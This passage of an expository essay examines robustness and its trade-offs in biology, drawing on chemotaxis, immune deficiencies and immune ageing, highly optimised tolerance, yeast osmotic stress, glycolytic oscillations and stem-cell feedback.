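His gene circuit shows how severe the difficulty can be. Such circuits are common, and in *E. coli* they occur far more often than they would in a random network. Let p be the amount of protein. The cell makes it at a rate a/(1 + bpⁿ) and removes it at a rate cp, where n is the number of copies that must join together to block the gene and b measures how strongly they block it. When repression is strong, the two rates balance at

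p ≈ (a / bc)^(1/(n+1)).

If n is 4, the maximum production rate a must rise 32-fold to double the protein level. An experimenter who measures the protein to within 10% therefore knows a only to within about 60%, even if b, c and n are known exactly. If they are not known exactly, the uncertainty in a is larger, because the level depends only on the combination a/bc, so doubling both a and c leaves it unchanged. The feedback amplifier is a more extreme case, because its output barely responds to its gain, which makes the output practically useless for estimating the gain.

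In chemotaxis, the precision of adaptation is 1 for almost any set of parameters, so an experimenter can learn almost nothing about them by measuring it. It is more informative to measure something that is not robust, such as the adaptation time, which depends strongly on the amount of CheR. Alon and colleagues defined the normal level of CheR in their altered strain as the level at which the cells took as long to adapt as unaltered ones. An experimenter can also break the feedback, for example by making production of the protein independent of its own level, so that p responds fully to changes in a.

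The same insensitivity can be an advantage. Biologists can rarely measure reaction rates inside a living cell, and Barkai and Leibler point out that a robust property can be understood without them. Csete and Doyle likewise note that one or two numbers are often enough to represent a well-regulated module in a model of a larger system. A biologist can ignore most of the details when predicting whether *E. coli* will adapt, but needs them to predict how a drug that blocks CheR will change the bacterium's behaviour.

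### Purpose and accident

When biologists infer what a part is for, they can mistake a by-product for the thing that evolution favoured.

Even in chemotaxis, the purpose of exact adaptation is not entirely settled. Alon and colleagues allowed that it might be a side effect of a mechanism that evolved for something else, such as amplifying weak signals. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* develops a similar idea. To find food, the cell has to estimate how fast the concentration is changing from noisy measurements. A device that measures only the rate of change reads zero at any constant concentration, so its output always returns to the same baseline. On this view, exact adaptation is a by-product of the bacterium evolving to measure change reliably.

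The evidence from mutants does not distinguish between these explanations, because a cell that adapts badly also measures change badly. Alon and colleagues also noted that other bacteria, including *Bacillus subtilis*, adapt exactly, which suggests that the property is useful. But these species inherited related chemotaxis proteins, so they are not independent cases. The choice of explanation matters to an engineer who wants to copy the mechanism, because it determines whether to judge the copy by how exactly it returns to its baseline or by how well it tracks a changing signal in noise.

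Feedback can also arise without having been selected for its steadying effect. Reeves and Fraser consider an enzyme that promotes its own production. In their example, a 1% increase in the rate at which the cell removes the enzyme lowers its level by 1.11%. If the enzyme also limits how fast the cell grows, more enzyme means faster growth, which dilutes the enzyme. With the same numerical values, the 1% increase then lowers the level by only about 0.58%. This negative feedback arises merely because cells get bigger, so an investigator who finds such a loop should keep in mind that it may not have evolved to regulate anything.

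Reeves and Fraser still defend the engineering analogy. They argue that evolution by natural selection should produce systems that look designed, so asking about purpose is useful however that appearance arose. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but it becomes risky when researchers treat a purpose as established because it is plausible. Better evidence comes from experiments that separate two candidate targets, as the chemotaxis mutants separated tumbling frequency from precision.

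### Analysing a machine whose design is known

It is hard to know how often reverse engineering succeeds in biology, because nobody can look up the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested common methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of all its 3,510 transistors, which let them record everything and remove any part, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

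They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling somewhat under half of the transistors stopped all three games, and disabling a similar number made no difference to any of them. The rest affected only one or two games. The transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed carry out basic operations, such as steps in adding numbers, that the other games did not depend on, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are specialized for that game. The transistors that made no difference may matter in other tasks, like the parts of the 777 in the wind tunnel, because starting three games is a narrow test of a general-purpose processor.

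Other methods worked little better. The activity of some transistors was related to the brightness of the pixel last drawn on the screen, as the activity of some neurons is related to what an animal sees, but this did not reveal what the transistors did. A search for common patterns of activity found a few real signals, including the clock that synchronises the chip. None of the analyses revealed the chip's organisation, including its registers, arithmetic unit and instructions. More data would not have helped, because the data were already complete and free of noise.

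One objection to the study is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Removing a single transistor often crashes the 6502, whereas brains constantly lose cells and keep working, and methods that suit brains might not suit chips. Besides recording activity and removing parts, neuroscientists form hypotheses about what a region computes and design experiments to test them, which Jonas and Kording for the most part did not do. The study is therefore not evidence that brains are beyond understanding, but it does show that these methods can produce orderly, publishable-looking results about a system while missing how it works, and that a researcher who did not already know how it worked would have had no warning.

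The chemotaxis work avoided this trap partly by luck. The system has few kinds of protein, and biochemists already knew what each one does. The experimenters also began with two models that made opposite predictions about one measurable quantity, and they varied the amounts of the proteins over a wide range as well as removing some of them. If they had only deleted CheR, they would have found cells that neither tumble nor adapt and learned that CheR is necessary, which is true in both models.

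## What models, patients and ageing show about the immune system

The immune system is much harder to study by removing parts than bacterial chemotaxis is. It has many more kinds of molecules and cells, and nobody can ethically delete a gene from a person to see what fails. Researchers instead rely on mice, simulations, and people born without one of the system's parts.

The immune system also has two main goals, which are to remove pathogens (microbes that cause disease) and to spare the body's own tissues. Either goal would be easy alone, since immune cells could simply attack everything or nothing. Together they conflict, because a cell that responds to looser matches catches more pathogens but also attacks healthy tissue more often. The disturbances the system must handle also cannot all be known in advance, since a person may encounter a virus that did not exist when they were born.

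### Diversity, selection and restraint

Lymphocytes do most of the immune system's recognition. They are white blood cells that include antibody-producing B cells and several kinds of T cell. Each lymphocyte has its own receptor, which binds to particular molecules, called antigens. The genome is too small to hold a separate gene for every receptor, so each developing cell assembles its receptor genes from randomly chosen segments, as the Nobel Prize's *Immune tolerance* (2025) explains. A typical human T-cell receptor has two chains, with 54 × 61 possible segment combinations for one and about 67 × 2 × 14 for the other, or roughly six million pairs. The cell also adds and trims DNA at random where the segments join, which produces most of the diversity and raises the theoretical total above 10¹⁵.

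Randomly generated receptors can match pathogens that no ancestor met, but some also match the body's own molecules. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where a gene called AIRE switches on proteins that normally occur only in other tissues. T cells that bind strongly to these proteins die, but some self-reactive cells still reach the bloodstream, even in healthy people. As a further safeguard, a T cell needs a second signal from the cell presenting the antigen to activate. If it binds without that signal, it becomes unresponsive.

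When a pathogen arrives, the few lymphocytes whose receptors bind to it multiply. Frank Macfarlane Burnet named this process clonal selection in 1957. Fifteen rounds of division turn one cell into about 33,000. The response takes several days, and until then the body depends on innate immunity, which is faster but less specific.

Some T cells restrain the immune response. In 1995, Shimon Sakaguchi and colleagues took T cells from healthy mice, removed those with the surface marker CD25, and injected the rest into mice that had no thymus. The recipients developed autoimmune disease in the thyroid, stomach and other organs. Mice that received the removed cells soon afterwards stayed healthy. One way these regulatory T cells restrain others is by taking up interleukin-2, a growth factor that T cells need. Activated T cells also release interleukin-2, so this is a form of negative feedback.

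After an infection, some of the successful lymphocytes survive for years as memory cells, which respond faster if the same pathogen returns. The body's defences also overlap. For example, antibodies can stop a virus from entering cells, and T cells can kill cells that are already infected.

A last kind of protection depends on differences between people. T cells recognise fragments of a pathogen's proteins only when HLA molecules display them on a cell's surface. HLA genes vary greatly from person to person, and each version displays different fragments. Suppose every set of HLA molecules fails to display one virus in a hundred. If everyone had the same set, one virus in a hundred would escape T cells in the whole population. If the sets differed enough, each virus would escape in only about 1% of people, so the average risk would be the same but the worst case would be far milder.

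Variety also seems to help within one person, who inherits HLA genes from both parents. In 1999, Mary Carrington and colleagues found that people with HIV developed AIDS later if they had two different versions of each of the three main class I HLA genes. But variety between people makes organ transplants harder, because the recipient's immune system attacks an organ with foreign HLA molecules.

### Living without one antibody

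IgA is the main antibody in saliva and in the mucus of the airways and gut. Between one person in 150 and one in 3,000 has little or none of it, depending on the population, according to Vosughimotlagh, Rasouli and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical manifestation for immunoglobulin A deficiency*. More than half of these people have no symptoms, and some learn of the deficiency only when they donate blood. *Understanding the natural history of selective IgA deficiency* estimates that only 10–35% of people with the deficiency have symptoms.

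But when Vosughimotlagh and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering 952 people with the deficiency, they found infections in about 65%. The rate is probably this high because doctors mostly test people who are already ill, so published patients don't represent everyone with the deficiency. The individual studies reported rates from 12% to 98%, which suggests they recruited very different groups. People whose deficiency was found by chance are a better guide to how well the rest of the immune system compensates.

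Much of the compensation seems to come from another antibody, IgM. *Secretory immunity with special reference to the oral cavity* describes a study in which IgA-deficient children with raised IgM in their saliva rarely had recurrent respiratory infections. Adults showed a similar tendency. Davison, Chidley and Jones (2025) point out in *Rigorous methodological approaches to address knowledge gaps in exercise, nutrition, immunity* that people who lack both antibodies have more respiratory infections than normal. We would expect this pattern if IgM substitutes for IgA, although people who lack both may have a wider defect that explains their infections.

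Davison and colleagues also give a tolerance, which is unusual in immunology. The risk of colds and similar infections rises only when the IgA in a person's saliva falls more than 60% below their healthy level. They add that nobody has established such a threshold for the other commonly used markers, so a reported 20% change in one of them may be harmless.

Many people with almost no IgA stay well, so it is puzzling that a 60% fall is associated with infections. IgM-producing cells may have time to take over in a lifelong deficiency but not after a sudden fall. Alternatively, the stress or heavy training that accompanies the fall may cause the infections, rather than the fall itself.

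### Living without an alarm relay

MyD88 is a protein that relays alarm signals inside cells. Nearly all Toll-like receptors, which detect molecules typical of microbes, depend on it, as do most receptors for the interleukin-1 family of inflammatory signals. A second protein, IRAK-4, passes the signal on, and losing either protein has much the same effect on a patient.

The effect is severe in mice. In *Experimental and natural infections in MyD88- and IRAK-4-deficient mice and humans* (2012), von Bernuth, Picard and colleagues counted the pathogens that grew faster in mice without MyD88 than in normal mice, and compared them with the invasive infections that doctors had found in patients.

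| Kind of pathogen | Grew faster in deficient mice | Caused invasive infections in patients by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 27 | 19 |
| Viruses | 8 | 0 |
| Parasites | 7 | 0 |
| Fungi | 4 | 0 |

The numbers of bacteria look similar, but *Modeling MyD88 Deficiency In Vitro Provides New Insights in Its Function* attributes more than 85% of patients' invasive infections to three species. The contrast is stark for viruses, parasites and fungi, since most of the 76 patients had probably been exposed to many of them.

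The deficiency is still dangerous. Thirty of the 76 patients had died, none older than seven. Survivors improve with age, however, and many adolescents and adults have stopped taking preventive antibiotics without developing invasive infections. The cause of this improvement is not well understood, but immune memory may gradually compensate for the deficiency.

The difference between mice and patients has several possible explanations. The two species may rely on MyD88 to different degrees, but von Bernuth and colleagues think the way the infection begins is more important. Experimenters often inject microbes into a mouse's blood, abdomen or brain, bypassing the skin and other barriers, whereas people usually catch them naturally in small doses. Laboratory mice are also inbred, so they lack the genetic variety that may help some patients compensate. Von Bernuth and colleagues suggest studying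 natural infections in MyD88-deficient mice, which would help separate these explanations.

*Pyogenic bacterial infections in humans with MyD88 deficiency* (von Bernuth, Picard and colleagues, 2008) concluded that the MyD88 pathway was essential against a few bacteria but redundant against most natural infections. The COVID-19 pandemic tested that conclusion with a new virus.

García-García, Pérez de Diego and colleagues (2023), in *Humans with inherited MyD88 and IRAK-4 deficiencies are predisposed to hypoxemic COVID-19*, studied 22 unvaccinated patients from eight countries, with an average age of about 11. Sixteen were hospitalised for pneumonia. Ten of these had dangerously low oxygen, and one died. The patients' odds of needing a mechanical ventilator were about 75 times those of people the same age in the general population (95% confidence interval 27 to 208). The probable cause is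 a lack of type I interferon, a signal that helps cells resist viruses. Certain blood cells release it when they detect the virus through TLR7, a receptor that depends on MyD88.

The sample may exaggerate the risk, because doctors are more likely to notice and report severe cases. For instance, two infants whose deficiency was unknown before the pandemic were both on ventilators. But even among the 20 patients with an earlier diagnosis, three needed ventilators, which is very rare in children and young adults. None of the patients who caught the later Omicron variant developed pneumonia, so the risk also depends on the strain.

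The earlier claim of redundancy was reasonable for the viruses the patients had met but did not hold for a wider range, just as airliner parts that seem useless in a wind tunnel matter in a storm. There was already some evidence against the claim. *Unlocking life-threatening COVID-19 through two types of inborn errors* notes that natural selection had removed harmful mutations from the genes for TLR7 and related virus sensors more strongly than from those for other Toll-like receptors, which was hard to explain if people could do without these sensors.

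### When self-tolerance fails

The body can compensate for the loss of IgA and for much of what MyD88 does, but not for the loss of regulatory T cells.

The first evidence came from scurfy mice, a strain that appeared by chance in an American laboratory in the 1940s. Males with the scurfy mutation died of a severe autoimmune disease. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell traced the cause to a region of the X chromosome with about 20 genes, where two extra DNA letters had disabled a previously unknown gene. They named it Foxp3. To check that this mutation caused the disease, they bred scurfy mice with mice that carried working copies of the gene, and male offspring with a working copy stayed healthy. In 2001 they and their collaborators showed that mutations in the human version, FOXP3, cause IPEX, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks many organs. It kills boys at a young age unless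 they receive a stem cell transplant.

Sakaguchi's team then found that regulatory T cells use Foxp3 and that adding the gene to ordinary T cells turned them into regulatory ones. According to the Nobel Prize account, losing this one cell type, which depends on one gene, is enough to break tolerance in both mice and humans. Removing self-reactive cells in the thymus does not make up for the loss. People with a defective AIRE gene also develop autoimmune disease, so regulatory T cells do not fully make up for a fault in the thymus either.

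Natural experiments give a skewed sample of the immune system's parts. People who compensate fully for a missing part seldom see a doctor, and embryos that cannot live without a part are never born. IgA deficiency became well known partly because antibodies in the blood are easy to measure. Many other harmless deficiencies may exist that nobody has looked for, so a list of known immune diseases probably understates the system's redundancy.

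Even a small autoimmune fault can have wide effects. Csete and Doyle give the example of primary biliary cirrhosis, now called primary biliary cholangitis, in which self-reactive lymphocytes damage the small bile ducts of the liver. Toxic bile acids build up and injure liver cells. Pressure rises in the veins that supply the liver, which can make connected veins burst. The pressure also distorts blood vessels in the spleen, which then traps platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. The injured liver also makes too little clotting protein, so any bleeding is worse. Eventually almost any organ, including the brain and kidneys, can fail.

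The damage spreads because the liver helps regulate many other organs. Treatment also carries risks. A patient who receives a new liver needs drugs to stop the immune system from rejecting it, and too high a dose leaves infections and tumours unchecked. Csete and Doyle's account describes one possible course of the disease and doesn't show how often small autoimmune faults spread in this way. Most such faults probably don't, since healthy people also have some self-reactive T cells.

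### A simulated lifetime of infections

We can learn what one part of the immune system does from patients who lack it, but ageing changes the whole system at once. Stromberg and Carlson (2006), in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*, simulated one reason immunity might decline with age even if no cell wears out. If the body can support only a fixed number of lymphocytes, each new memory cell takes the place of a naive cell, one that has not yet met its antigen.

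In their model, every antigen and every receptor has a position on a two-dimensional map. A receptor binds best to an antigen at the same position, and the fit weakens with distance along a bell curve. During an infection, the amount of antigen A changes as

dA/dt = βA − ρFA − A∫γE dy,

where β is the pathogen's growth rate. The second term is capture by dendritic cells, which present the antigen to lymphocytes; F is the number still free to do so and ρ is the rate of capture. The last term is killing by short-lived effector cells E, weighted by their fit γ and added up over all receptor positions y. Lymphocytes with a good fit divide fastest. In the simulations, 38% of their daughters become effector cells and the rest become memory cells.

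Stromberg and Carlson measure the severity of an infection by its loss, the total amount of antigen over time, L = ∫A dt. They first simulated two identical infections, one after the other, with a single antigen. The loss fell by 83%, from 8,860 in the first infection to 1,525 in the second, because the first had left many more matching memory cells.

A separate simulation covered a lifetime of 400 infections. The map was a grid of 70 by 70 positions with 33,000 lymphocytes, about seven per position. There were 36 kinds of infection, a few common and most rare, placed so far apart on the map that memory of one gave no help against another. After each infection, the program calculated the loss from an approximate formula, added the new memory cells, and scattered the remaining naive cells at random so that the total returned to 33,000. Stromberg and Carlson combined 600 such runs to find the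 distribution of losses.

At the start, all the infections would have caused similar losses. As memory cells built up, the expected loss (the average over the 36 infections, weighted by how common each is) fell to its lowest point after about 250 infections, then rose. By 400 infections there were hardly any naive cells left, and a rare infection the system had not encountered before could cause an enormous loss.

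The variation between infections grew throughout, even while the average improved. A smaller example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 100 cells and two diseases, one causing 90% of infections and the other 10%. The loss from a disease is 1,000 divided by the number of cells that match it.

| Cells matching the common and the rare disease | Loss from the common disease | Loss from the rare disease | Expected loss |
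|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 75 and 25 | 13.3 | 40 | 16 |
| 95 and 5 | 10.5 | 200 | 29.5 |

Moving cells towards the common disease lowers the average at first but makes the worst case worse from the start. In the full simulation, too, parts of the map were already more vulnerable after 250 infections than before any. The system at 250 infections is therefore better than the initial one if judged by the average, but worse if judged by the worst case. Stromberg and Carlson present the model as an example of highly optimised tolerance, a general theory of systems that become fragile to rare events as they adapt to common ones.

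### How far the model matches real ageing

The model treats B and T cells as one kind of lymphocyte and omits helper T cells and the mutations by which B cells improve their antibodies. It also assumes that cells and antigens mix evenly through the body and that one infection ends long before the next begins. Receptors probably need a map with five to eight dimensions, but Stromberg and Carlson report that using more dimensions does not dramatically affect the results. They also report that neither a different curve for the fit nor a different distribution of infections changes the overall pattern. The timing depends on the parameters, so 250 and 400 infections do not correspond to particular ages.

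Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that memory cells never die between infections while the total number of cells stays fixed, so naive cells must eventually run short. The simulation therefore shows that crowding out could cause a decline, but not how much of the real decline it causes. The second is that the model replaces naive cells without any limit except the total. In humans, the thymus, which supplies new T cells, begins to shrink soon after puberty, so older people would have fewer naive T cells even if memory cells took up no room.

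COVID-19 showed how people of different ages cope with an unfamiliar virus. García-García and colleagues cite a fatality rate among unvaccinated people of 0.001% at age 5 and 10% at age 85. This 10,000-fold increase is consistent with the simulation, in which old age brings fragility to new infections. But older people also have weaker hearts and lungs, and their immune systems go wrong in ways the model leaves out. About 15–20% of patients with critical COVID-19 pneumonia already had antibodies against their own type I interferons, and the proportion was higher in those over 70. These patients were vulnerable to the virus partly because their self-tolerance had failed, so the two targets are connected.

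*Multi-omic profiling reveals age-related immune dynamics in healthy adults* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Gong and colleagues analysed blood from more than 300 people and found that T cells accumulated more age-related changes in gene activity than other immune cells did. Inflammation did not account for these changes, and neither did infection with cytomegalovirus, a common lifelong virus that greatly expands the number of memory T cells. This counts against the idea that past infections are the main cause of immune ageing. However, the study did not test how well people resisted unfamiliar pathogens, so it does not rule out the crowding that Stromberg and Carlson describe.

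### Robust, strong or antifragile?

Immunologists and philosophers also disagree about which words best describe the immune system. Truchetet and Pradeu (2018) argue in *Re-thinking our understanding of immunity* that robustness is a useful concept for the system's role in repairing tissue. They identify two mechanisms, redundancy and plasticity (the ability of cells to change what they do). *Immune-Mediated Repair* adds that repair and defence are hard to separate, because the same type of response may heal a wound or wall off a parasitic worm.

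Repair is a third target, and it can conflict with the other two. An immune response that clears an infection may damage the tissue around it, and excessive repair leaves scar tissue that stops an organ from working properly.

Zach and Greslehner (2023), in *Understanding immunity*, object to the more popular description of immune systems as ranging from weak to strong. IPEX is hard to rank this way because it is an immune deficiency in which the immune response is too strong. Some people have antibodies that destroy their own neutrophils, the white blood cells that attack bacteria. Their immune response is too strong against their own cells, which makes it too weak against bacteria. Someone without a spleen is highly vulnerable to certain bacteria for life but copes normally with many viruses.

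Measuring the amount of some immune component does not make "strength" a good description of immunity. Zach and Greslehner cite a study in which patients who died of COVID-19 had produced about as many antibodies as survivors, but later. Zach and Greslehner propose describing immunity by its context, regulation and trade-offs instead.

Their criticism is convincing, and it applies equally to calling an immune system "robust" without saying to what. Specifying the target, the disturbance, the range and the tolerance avoids most of the problem. For example, the person without a spleen is robust to many viruses but not to those bacteria. Context, regulation and trade-offs are less precise concepts, which help identify the right questions but don't predict particular answers.

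A bolder claim is that the immune system is antifragile, the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for things that gain from stress. *Multiscale information processing in the immune system* (Navarro Quiroz, Villarreal Camacho and colleagues, 2025) gives four examples. Exposure to an antigen triggers mutations that improve antibodies; clonal selection amplifies the cells that work best; memory makes the next response faster; and innate cells can undergo lasting changes that strengthen later responses, which immunologists call trained immunity.

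These processes improve the immune response, and a robustness claim that only limits how far a target may move does not capture that improvement. But the first three mostly improve the response to the same pathogen or a similar one. In Stromberg and Carlson's simulation, a second infection causes only 17% of the loss caused by the first, while the response to unrelated infections slowly gets worse. On average, the simulated system benefits from infections up to about the 250th and is harmed by later ones. Trained immunity better supports a general claim because it can help against a different microbe.

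Some infections also leave the system worse off. In 2019, Michael Mina and colleagues reported that measles had wiped out 11% to 73% of the range of antibodies that unvaccinated children had built up against other pathogens. As with "robust", anyone who calls the immune system "antifragile" therefore needs to specify which stress, how much of it, and what improves. Navarro Quiroz and colleagues offer a conceptual framework, not an experiment. Testing it would require comparing how people or animals with different infection histories cope with a range of unrelated pathogens.

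## Whether robustness in one place must be paid for in another

Several of the systems described so far became more robust to one disturbance but less robust to another. A feedback loop that suppresses slow disturbances amplifies some faster ones, as Bode's integral requires, and a simulated immune system became more vulnerable to rare infections as it adapted to common ones. Many researchers describe complex systems as "robust yet fragile". This is hard to dispute, because no system withstands everything. A stronger claim is that every gain in robustness requires a loss somewhere else, so a designer can only choose where the system is weak. Theorems support this claim under particular conditions, while simulations and experiments give mixed results.

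### Highly optimised tolerance

The immune simulation was an example of highly optimised tolerance, a theory Carlson and Doyle set out in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. They attribute the fragility to limited resources, which help most on average when used mainly against common disturbances.

Suppose that one accident happens each year: a common one with probability 0.99 or a rare one with probability 0.01. A designer has 10 units of protection to divide between them, and the loss from an accident is 1 divided by the protection against it. With r units against the common accident, the expected loss is

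0.99/r + 0.01/(10 − r).

This is lowest when protection against each accident is proportional to the square root of its probability, which gives about 9.09 units to the likelier accident and 0.91 to the other.

| Units against the common and the rare accident | Loss from the common accident | Loss from the rare accident | Expected loss | Expected loss if both become equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
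| 5 and 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9.09 and 0.91 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The optimised division does better than the equal one unless the rare accident's probability rises above about 9%, nine times the original estimate. In the last row, a small retreat from the optimum raises the expected loss by about 7% but nearly halves the loss if the two accidents become equally likely. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often back off from peak performance in this way.

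The square-root rule also means that an accident a hundred times rarer gets a tenth of the protection and does ten times the damage. This relation between size and frequency is a power law, and Carlson and Doyle suggest it is one reason the sizes of power cuts and other disasters follow power laws.

Carlson and Doyle's model is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold trees afterwards. When trees are placed at random, the yield falls above a critical density, because most trees are then connected and one spark can burn nearly all of them. Carlson and Doyle also had a program plant trees one at a time, always choosing the square that gave the highest expected yield for a known pattern of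 sparks. This forest reached yields above 0.9. Firebreaks divided it into groups of trees, which were small where sparks were common and large where sparks were rare.

If sparks instead land evenly, they hit each group of trees in proportion to its size, so large fires become more common than small ones. A single stray tree in a firebreak also lets the fire spread to the next group. A forest with randomly placed trees has neither weakness, but its fires are larger on average to begin with. The designed forest is therefore fragile in that it can do much worse than it usually does, but not necessarily worse than a random one. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system.

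The trade-off in the worked case depends on the limit of 10 units. With 14.09 units, the designer could put 9.09 against the common accident and 5 against the rare one, and so do as well against each as the better of the two original divisions. *Trade-offs Among Resilience, Robustness, Stability, and Performance* (Inouye, Brosi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes trade-offs that come from limited resources, like this one, from those that come from how a network's parts are connected. Extra resources may not help with the second kind.

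### Yeast in oscillating salt

Yeast cells in salty water make glycerol, which keeps them from losing too much water. A signalling protein called Hog1 switches on this response. Hog1's activity peaks about five minutes after the salt rises and fades within half an hour, even if the salt remains. If the salt disappears, Hog1 switches off almost at once. The cell is then ready to respond again, which is useful when an evaporating puddle becomes steadily saltier.

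Mitchell, Wei and Lim (2015), in *Oscillatory stress stimulation uncovers an Achilles’ heel*, looked for a pattern of salt exposure that this system handles badly. They switched the fluid around the cells between low and high salt, with periods from half a minute to 128 minutes. Total salt exposure was the same at every period, but the cells grew most slowly at eight minutes.

The reason is that Hog1's effects on gene activity last for hours and so add up. When the salt alternates every half minute, Hog1 has no time to build up. When the cycle takes two hours, each response finishes, but responses are rare. At intermediate periods, every pulse sets off a nearly full response soon after the last one, so the cells respond as if the salt were rising without end. A single rise in salt increased the activity of a reporter gene about 50-fold, and the increase then faded. Eight hours of eight-minute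 oscillations increased it about 450-fold and also switched on a separate response to starvation.

Mitchell and colleagues then tried to repair the weakness by giving yeast a bacterial protein that slowly disables active Hog1, which makes the response harder to trigger again. The altered cells grew as well as normal ones after a single rise in salt, and much faster when the salt level oscillated. But when the salt rose in steps, as it might during evaporation, they grew more slowly than normal cells.

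This is direct evidence of a trade-off, because the same change helped in one environment and did harm in another. But it concerns only one change, and a different one might work under both patterns. Resources may matter too, since *Yeast cell responses and survival during periodic osmotic stress* reports that survival under this kind of stress depends on whether glucose is available. Mitchell and colleagues think the weakness has done yeast little harm, because such regular oscillations are unlikely in nature. That fits Carlson and Doyle's account, although nobody has measured how often wild yeast encounters these oscillations.

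### A limit on glycolysis

Glycolysis, the process by which cells break down glucose to make ATP, uses two molecules of ATP per glucose molecule before it produces four. A shortage of ATP can therefore slow the process that would relieve it. Feedback counters this slowdown, because ATP inhibits an early enzyme, PFK, which works faster when ATP runs low.

Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, studied how strong this feedback can be. In a simple version of their model, with h the strength of the feedback, a lasting rise of δ in the demand for ATP lowers its level by

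δ / (h − 1).

Strong feedback therefore keeps ATP steady, but the system is stable only if

0 < h − 1 < k + 2g,

where k is the rate of the later reactions and g is the strength of a second feedback, through which ATP inhibits a later enzyme called PK. If k is 3 and there is no second feedback, h must stay below 4, so a 3% rise in demand lowers ATP by more than 1%. With any stronger feedback, the ATP level starts to oscillate.

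The cell can relax this limit by making more enzyme, which raises k but uses energy and materials. It can also use the second feedback, which requires a more complex enzyme. With g equal to 1, h can approach 6, and the same rise in demand can then lower ATP by only a little over 0.6%.

A cleverer controller acting on PFK could not escape the problem altogether. For any linear controller that keeps the system stable, the sensitivity function S, which measures how much of a disturbance remains at each frequency, has a peak of at least

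|(z + p) / (z − p)|,

where p is the unstable pole of the reactions without control and z, in this version of the model, equals k. For k = 3 the minimum peak is about 1.55 without the second feedback and 1.37 with it. Chandra and colleagues also derived a stricter form of Bode's integral, in which most of the amplification has to occur at frequencies below about z. For the X-29, Stein had to estimate a comparable limit from the hardware, whereas here it follows from the chemistry.

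Biochemists had known since the 1960s that glycolysis can oscillate but did not know what the oscillations were for. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the oscillations have no purpose and are a side effect of the trade-off. To test the theory, they grew yeast in ethanol, which lowers the amounts of some glycolytic enzymes, starved the cells briefly, and then switched them to glucose without oxygen. Some of these cells fluctuated before settling down, while cells grown in glucose did not. The result fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because growing cells in ethanol changes much more than k. No isolated cell oscillated indefinitely. Experimenters have seen sustained oscillations only in extracts from broken cells and in dense suspensions, which suggests that intact cells normally operate well inside the limit.

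### Changing the topology of stem cells

Khammash compares two ways in which a tissue could control its stem cells. In one, called renewal control, each daughter of a dividing stem cell either remains a stem cell or becomes a mature cell that no longer divides. If the probability of remaining a stem cell stays above one half, the stem cells multiply without limit, and if it stays below one half they die out. Feedback from the mature cells solves this problem. Khammash sets the probability to

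p = 1 / [3/2 + ½(x/a)ⁿ],

where x is the number of mature cells, n is the strength of the feedback, and a is the number at which p is exactly one half. The tissue then settles at x = a, even if mature cells start to die at a higher constant rate.

Fluctuating losses are harder to handle because Bode's trade-off applies here too. Whatever the value of n, the amplification of faster fluctuations roughly offsets the suppression of slow ones. Part of the difficulty is that the system first responds in the wrong direction, like a car with rear-wheel steering. When more daughters remain stem cells, fewer become mature cells, so the number of mature cells drops before the larger pool of stem cells can raise it.

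In the alternative, fate control, daughter cells have a third option, such as dying, going dormant or becoming another kind of cell. Feedback can then raise or lower the other two probabilities together, which removes the initial response in the wrong direction. In Khammash's calculations, this topology suppresses disturbances much better and has a far smaller peak of amplification. It increases the total robustness available, which no adjustment of n could do. But in Khammash's version, only a quarter of the daughters become mature cells at equilibrium, compared with half under renewal control, so the same tissue needs twice as many stem-cell divisions. The extra divisions are wasteful unless the daughters that take the third option are useful.

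Some tissues have branching of this kind, but the comparison is between two mathematical models. It shows that a trade-off within one topology need not apply to another. It does not establish whether the branching evolved because of robustness.

### Networks that respond easily

*Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proved a more general trade-off between robustness and responsiveness for networks with linear dynamics. Its measure of robustness, r, is the size of the smallest change in connection strengths that makes the network unstable. Its measure of responsiveness, R, is how strongly the network reacts to signals entering at certain nodes, called drivers.

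The idea is clearest for a single node that returns to zero at rate s after a push:

dx/dt = −sx + u.

The node becomes unstable if someone weakens the return by s, so r = s, and its responsiveness is 1/(2s). With s = 1 the responsiveness is 0.5, and with s = 0.1 it is 5. The node that is easier to push is also closer to instability. For a network of n nodes whose connections are equally strong in both directions, with m drivers,

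R ≤ (m/n) × 1/(2r).

If a network grows while m stays the same, this upper limit on R falls unless r falls too. Adding drivers raises the limit without making the network more fragile, and the limit is looser in networks with one-way connections. Pasqualetti and colleagues also found the trade-off in simulations. For example, model ecosystems became both more responsive and more fragile when an algorithm rewired them to increase the total number of organisms.

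The theorem is sound, but its importance depends on whether responsiveness is desirable. The measure does not distinguish a reaction to random noise from a reaction to a useful command. A network of neurons may need to react strongly to weak signals, but a power grid should react as little as possible to a fallen line, so low responsiveness in this sense may not harm it.

### Systems with room to improve

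Kitano had earlier argued for trade-offs in biology, but in *Violations of robustness trade-offs* (2010) he argued that a trade-off may constrain only a system that is already close to its optimum. In the example with two accidents, a system with 4 units of protection against one, 1 against the other and 5 unused can reduce both losses by using the spare units.

This is clearly correct, but it makes the general claim hard to test. Whenever a system improves in every respect, a defender of trade-offs can say it was not yet optimal. A fair test needs an independent way to tell how close a system is to its optimum.

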